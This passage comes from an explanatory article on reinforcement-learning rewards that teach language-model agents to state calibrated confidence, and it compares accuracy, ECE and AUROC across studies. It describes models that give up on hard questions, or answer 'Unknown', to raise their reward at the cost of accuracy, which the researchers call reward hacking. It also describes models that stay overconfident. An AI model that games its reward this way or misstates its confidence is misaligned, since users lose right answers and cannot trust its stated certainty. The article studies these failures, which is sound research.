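|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts all 100 | 34 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.75 |
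| Gives up on 80 | 18 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.99 |

A model that gives up gets 16 fewer answers right, yet no measure of its confidence gets worse and two get much better, because an answer is easy to recognize as wrong when the model has made no effort to get it right. Readers therefore need to consider a lower calibration error together with AUROC, and both together with accuracy.

The agent that gave up is still better for some users, such as those who act only on confident answers. It gives them 21 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The ordinary agent's confidence averages about 96%, so nearly all of its 65 wrong answers look trustworthy too. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, acting on confident answers scores about +18 with the first agent and −30 with the second. An agent that attempted the hard questions and stated low confidence on them would be more useful than either.

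The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a flaw in the reward. But at λ = 1, an attempt with probability p of being right and a stated confidence of p earns p² on average, which is never less than the 0 points for giving up. The problem may be the model's overconfidence at the start of training. Before training, it stated about 90% confidence in its wrong answers when it could search. An attempt with a 30% chance of being right and 90% stated confidence earns −0.27 on average at λ = 1, so giving up would immediately increase the reward, though stating 30% confidence would increase it more. At λ = 1/3, the same attempt earns +0.11 on average, so giving up would reduce the reward.

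This can't be the whole explanation, because the model that Damani and colleagues trained also started out very overconfident and kept its accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, likewise found that a 3-billion-parameter model without search stayed close to its ordinary accuracy at λ = 1. They then tried λ = 2, where an honest attempt earns an average reward of p(2p − 1), so giving up scores higher whenever p is below 0.5. Accuracy fell from 21.0% under the ordinary reward to 9.6% on the hardest third of their HotpotQA questions, but only from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest third. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. It gave up almost entirely on one set of mathematics problems but lost no accuracy on another, so a flawed reward does not always lead to this behavior.

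### Keeping every right answer above every wrong one

At λ = 1, a right answer with 0% confidence and a wrong answer with 0% confidence both earn 0 points. *The Confidence Dichotomy* proposes a reward that keeps them apart, called the margin-separated calibration reward (the margin reward in the table). With two positive weights β₁ and β₂, it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

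The reward gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. On SimpleQA Verified, the 3-billion-parameter model was 36.6% accurate with this reward, slightly better than with ordinary training. Its ECE fell by about two thirds and its AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763. The other two models' accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point, and their AUROC rose by about 0.06.

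The separation alone does not guarantee honest confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward changes with q at the rate

$$2\beta_1\, p(1-q) - 2\beta_2\,(1-p)q,$$

which is zero at

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)}.$$

A model does best by stating its actual chance of being right, p, at every level of p only if β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67%, so training on this reward encourages overconfidence. If β₂ is twice β₁, it does best by stating 33%.

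With equal weights β, the reward simplifies to

$$R = (1+\beta)\left[y - \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}(q-y)^2\right].$$

The margin reward is the weighted Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β) and a different scale. Setting β = 1/2 gives λ = 1/3, so with equal weights the two rewards differ only in how strong the penalty is. Any λ below 1 gives every right answer a higher reward than any wrong one. Training with the margin reward gave higher accuracy and lower ECE than training with λ = 1/3 for all three models on all three datasets, but most of the differences were small.

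### Rescaling instead of training

A much cheaper way to lower calibration error is temperature scaling, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues tested on image classifiers. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T. For a single confidence q, the new value is

$$q' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/T}}.$$

Rescaling with T = 1.5 lowers a confidence of 95% to 88%. It doesn't change the order of the confidences, so the AUROC stays the same. In the last row of the SimpleQA table, rescaling lowered the ECE only from 0.610 to 0.583.

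That is a weak comparison for ECE because the researchers fixed T at 1.5 instead of following the usual practice of choosing the value that works best on questions with known answers. Even the best T would not be enough, since the formula moves confidences toward 50% but never past it, and the model was right on only 35% of the questions. Histogram binning has no such limit and could have brought the ECE close to zero. The stronger argument for training is the higher AUROC, which neither rescaling method can provide.

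### Live web search and mathematics with code

The researchers also tested the agents on SimpleQA Verified, with live web search in place of the 2018 Wikipedia collection. They report better calibration than after ordinary training, with accuracy within a point for all three models. Discrimination did not always improve. The 3-billion-parameter model's AUROC was 0.823, compared with 0.659 after ordinary training, but Qwen3-4B's was 0.765, compared with 0.825. Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, so its AUROC is based on only about 150 mistakes.

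For mathematics with code, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the 3-billion-parameter model with the margin reward, so the results test whether the reward works on another task, not whether what the search agents learned transfers. The ECE fell from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, from 0.687 to 0.519 on AIME 2025 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. The AUROC on AIME 2024 rose only from 0.49 to 0.55. On the hard problems, the model was still severely overconfident and could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

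### Replications on other models

Later tests of RLCR differ in how much it lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 32.8% of the AIME 2024 problems after RLCR and 40.0% after ordinary training, a difference of about two problems in 30. Averaged over their five sets of mathematics problems, the difference was less than a point, and RLCR raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.75. On a set of programming problems, accuracy was 26.7% after RLCR and 32.0% after ordinary training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* used the same model and found no loss on mathematics, where accuracy was 65.3% after RLCR and 64.2% after ordinary training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy peaked after about 400 training steps and then fell while the Brier score kept improving, so the result can also depend on when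 training stops.

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because training that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence. They therefore reward the answer text only for correctness and the confidence text only for calibration. This gave an average accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and a slightly lower ECE. However, separating the rewards does not guarantee good discrimination. When Damani and colleagues trained only the uncertainty analysis and confidence of an ordinarily trained model, accuracy did not change and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53.

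Another obstacle is that a model can learn only from the confidences it states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* found that, before training, three models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, so the reward could seldom reinforce a low one. The researchers therefore first trained Qwen3-8B on examples with confidences spread over the whole range. On eight sets of general questions, this step alone lowered the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding RLCR afterward brought the ECE to 0.18 and the AUROC to 0.71, both better than with RLCR alone.

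A similar reward hardly changed the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, the largest model in these experiments. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), its average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps. Its ECE still varied between 0.12 and 0.22 because its accuracy varied. The researchers had done little tuning, so their settings may explain the result better than the model's size does.
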